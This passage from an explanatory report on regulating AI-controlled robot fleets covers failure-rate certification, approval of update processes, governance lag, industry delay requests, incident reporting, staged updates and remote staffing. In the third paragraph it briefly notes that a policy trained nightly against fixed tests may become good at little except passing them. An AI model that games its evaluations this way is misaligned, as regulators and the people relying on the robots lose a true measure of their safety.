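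attempts needed = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* made 9,834 attempts in a day, so they would need about three days. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take them ten months. The policy would have to stay the same throughout, but that fleet's policy changed repeatedly in a single day. The results would apply only to the conditions tested.

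One way around this is to certify a fixed layer of protection and let the policy change. A separate safety computer could limit a robot's speed and force no matter what the policy does, which fits the EU's requirement that learning machines stay within defined limits. This is probably the best approach to collisions. But robots could still fill both lifts or let go of a patient without exceeding either limit.

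Another option is to approve the process by which the policy changes. The AI Act already allows this to some extent, since changes don't need a new assessment if the provider set them out in advance and the first assessment covered them. Nobody can list all the behaviours a learning fleet will acquire, but the provider could specify which tests each new policy must pass. The weakness is that if a company trains against the same tests every night, its policy may become good at little except passing them.

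Perlo and colleagues find similar uncertainty about who should test robots. They think it unrealistic to expect laboratories that check materials and locks to evaluate robots that can move freely through homes and schools. They propose that national bodies certify robots before use, with stricter tests for riskier settings, and that each robot come with a "model card" describing its training, its safety results and where it is meant to operate. They also want the law to specify who is liable if someone is hurt by an older robot running a new AI model.

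### Governance lag

Liu argues that the central risk of robots with general AI is the delay between their spread and an effective public response. In this account, governments are slow to find out where robots work and what they do, slow to act once they know, and slow to help the people who lose out. Liu counts a response only when it changes an enforceable duty, starts a formal review or delivers real support, so a minister's speech doesn't end the delay.

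Liu's paper argues that delay makes other harms worse by preventing people from dealing with them early, which is a weaker claim than the one in its title. Liu also concedes that most robots with general AI are still at the research, pilot or early commercial stage. The paper is mainly about jobs, but the reports it proposes would also help with dependence on robots. In these reports, large operators would regularly disclose which systems and model versions they use, where, for which tasks and for how many hours, and how human work has changed.

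Liu suggests a review when robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 per cent in a year while people's hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10 per cent. If the hospital's robots went from 100,000 hours to 130,000 in a year, and its porters from 40,000 to 35,000, the hospital would meet both conditions. The warning would be useful because it would come while the hospital still had porters. Liu presents the thresholds as illustrations and has not tested them. They would miss a hospital that replaced its porters slowly, by 5 per cent a year.

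Many AI rules concentrate on the model and on tests before its release, so they may also miss important risks. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this approach overlooks abilities a model gains after release. When a model controls a robot, its mistakes can cause physical harm, and continued learning can make a safe model unsafe. Wide use adds dangers that testing a single copy would not reveal, such as the same flaw in every copy or failures that spread from system to system.

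In Robocurve's bottle experiment, for example, the same language model did much better with improved controls for the arms. A test of the model before its release would not have included those controls. But the release of GPT-6 Astra itself brought a large improvement in robot control, so testing models still matters a great deal. Goemans and colleagues accept this and want further rules for complete systems, the companies that provide them, interactions between AI agents, and cloud services.

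### The case for waiting

Rules written early can make the wrong design a legal requirement. If a regulator had required every emergency stop to cut the power immediately, humanoids would fall over when somebody pressed the button. A rule requiring new approval for every update could have delayed the improvements Waymo made after the blackout.

In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked the EU to delay the new cybersecurity requirements until December 2027 because the standards would arrive too late. They also estimate that compliance costs more than €1 million for each platform design, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. A cost of €1 million adds €100 to the cost of each robot if a maker builds 10,000, but €10,000 if it builds only 100. Such costs could drive out small makers and leave more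 robots running the same few policies.

The manufacturers had at first also asked to delay independent assessment of learning safety systems by at least two years, but they later dropped that request without giving a reason. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed both delays. According to IBF Solutions, it argued that manufacturers had known about the dangers of remote access since the 2006 directive, and that those who had done nothing so far wouldn't use the extra time either.

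The unions have the better case on remote access, as the flaws in Unitree's robots showed. The manufacturers' complaint about late standards is also fair, and the Commission seems to agree that the process is too slow. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed faster standard-setting in October. Rules that require a result, such as a safe stop, are less likely to block a better design than rules that prescribe a method.

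### Rules written for fleets

A register of deployed robots would be fairly cheap. It could list each operator, the number of robots they run, the robots' policy version and an emergency contact. When somebody found a flaw in one version, the authorities would know how many robots were running that version and whom to call. Drone rules go further and require each aircraft to broadcast its location, but that would be a poor model for household robots because burglars and hackers could use the broadcasts to find them.

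Requiring reports of fleet-wide incidents would probably do the most good for its cost. Many rules require a report only after injury or serious damage, so an incident in which a hundred robots stop together and hurt nobody may not have to be reported. A better trigger would be the number of robots affected, for example 50 robots or 5 per cent of a fleet within an hour. Public reports could also explain events like the Wuhan stoppage. Perlo and colleagues also want robots to carry "black boxes" that record their sensor data before an accident. They acknowledge the loss of privacy, which would be great in a home or a hospital.

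Regulators could require operators to test their stop functions on working fleets and report how many robots reached a safe state, and how quickly. If all 300 robots in a test stop, the formula for clean attempts gives 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 1 in 100 would fail, which could still leave almost 100 running in a fleet of 10,000. The test is worth doing anyway, because the most likely problems, such as a basement without a signal, should show up in a much smaller trial.

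A legal duty to stage updates would stop a company from changing every robot overnight. A fixed waiting period would hold up urgent security fixes, so the law could instead require a written plan, a record of each release and a working way to restore the old version. It would also have to cover robots that take orders from a language model in the cloud, because the model's provider might change the policy without the robot's maker doing anything. Liu's principle that responsibility should follow control is sensible here. Under it, the provider would have to announce changes, and the operator would have to test them before its robots used the new version.

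Minimum remote staffing is the hardest of these rules to write well. If the law required Waymo's ratio of one person for every 43 robots, the invented fleet of 800 delivery robots would need 19 people. That is nearly four times as many as the company has on duty, but less than a quarter of the 80 it needs in heavy snow. A fixed ratio also wouldn't let operators reduce staffing when they make robots that need less help.

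It would be better to test how quickly an operator responds to a surge of requests. A regulator could send simulated requests from a third of the fleet at once and measure how long the robots wait. An operator that did badly could hire more people, improve its robots or run fewer of them in bad weather.
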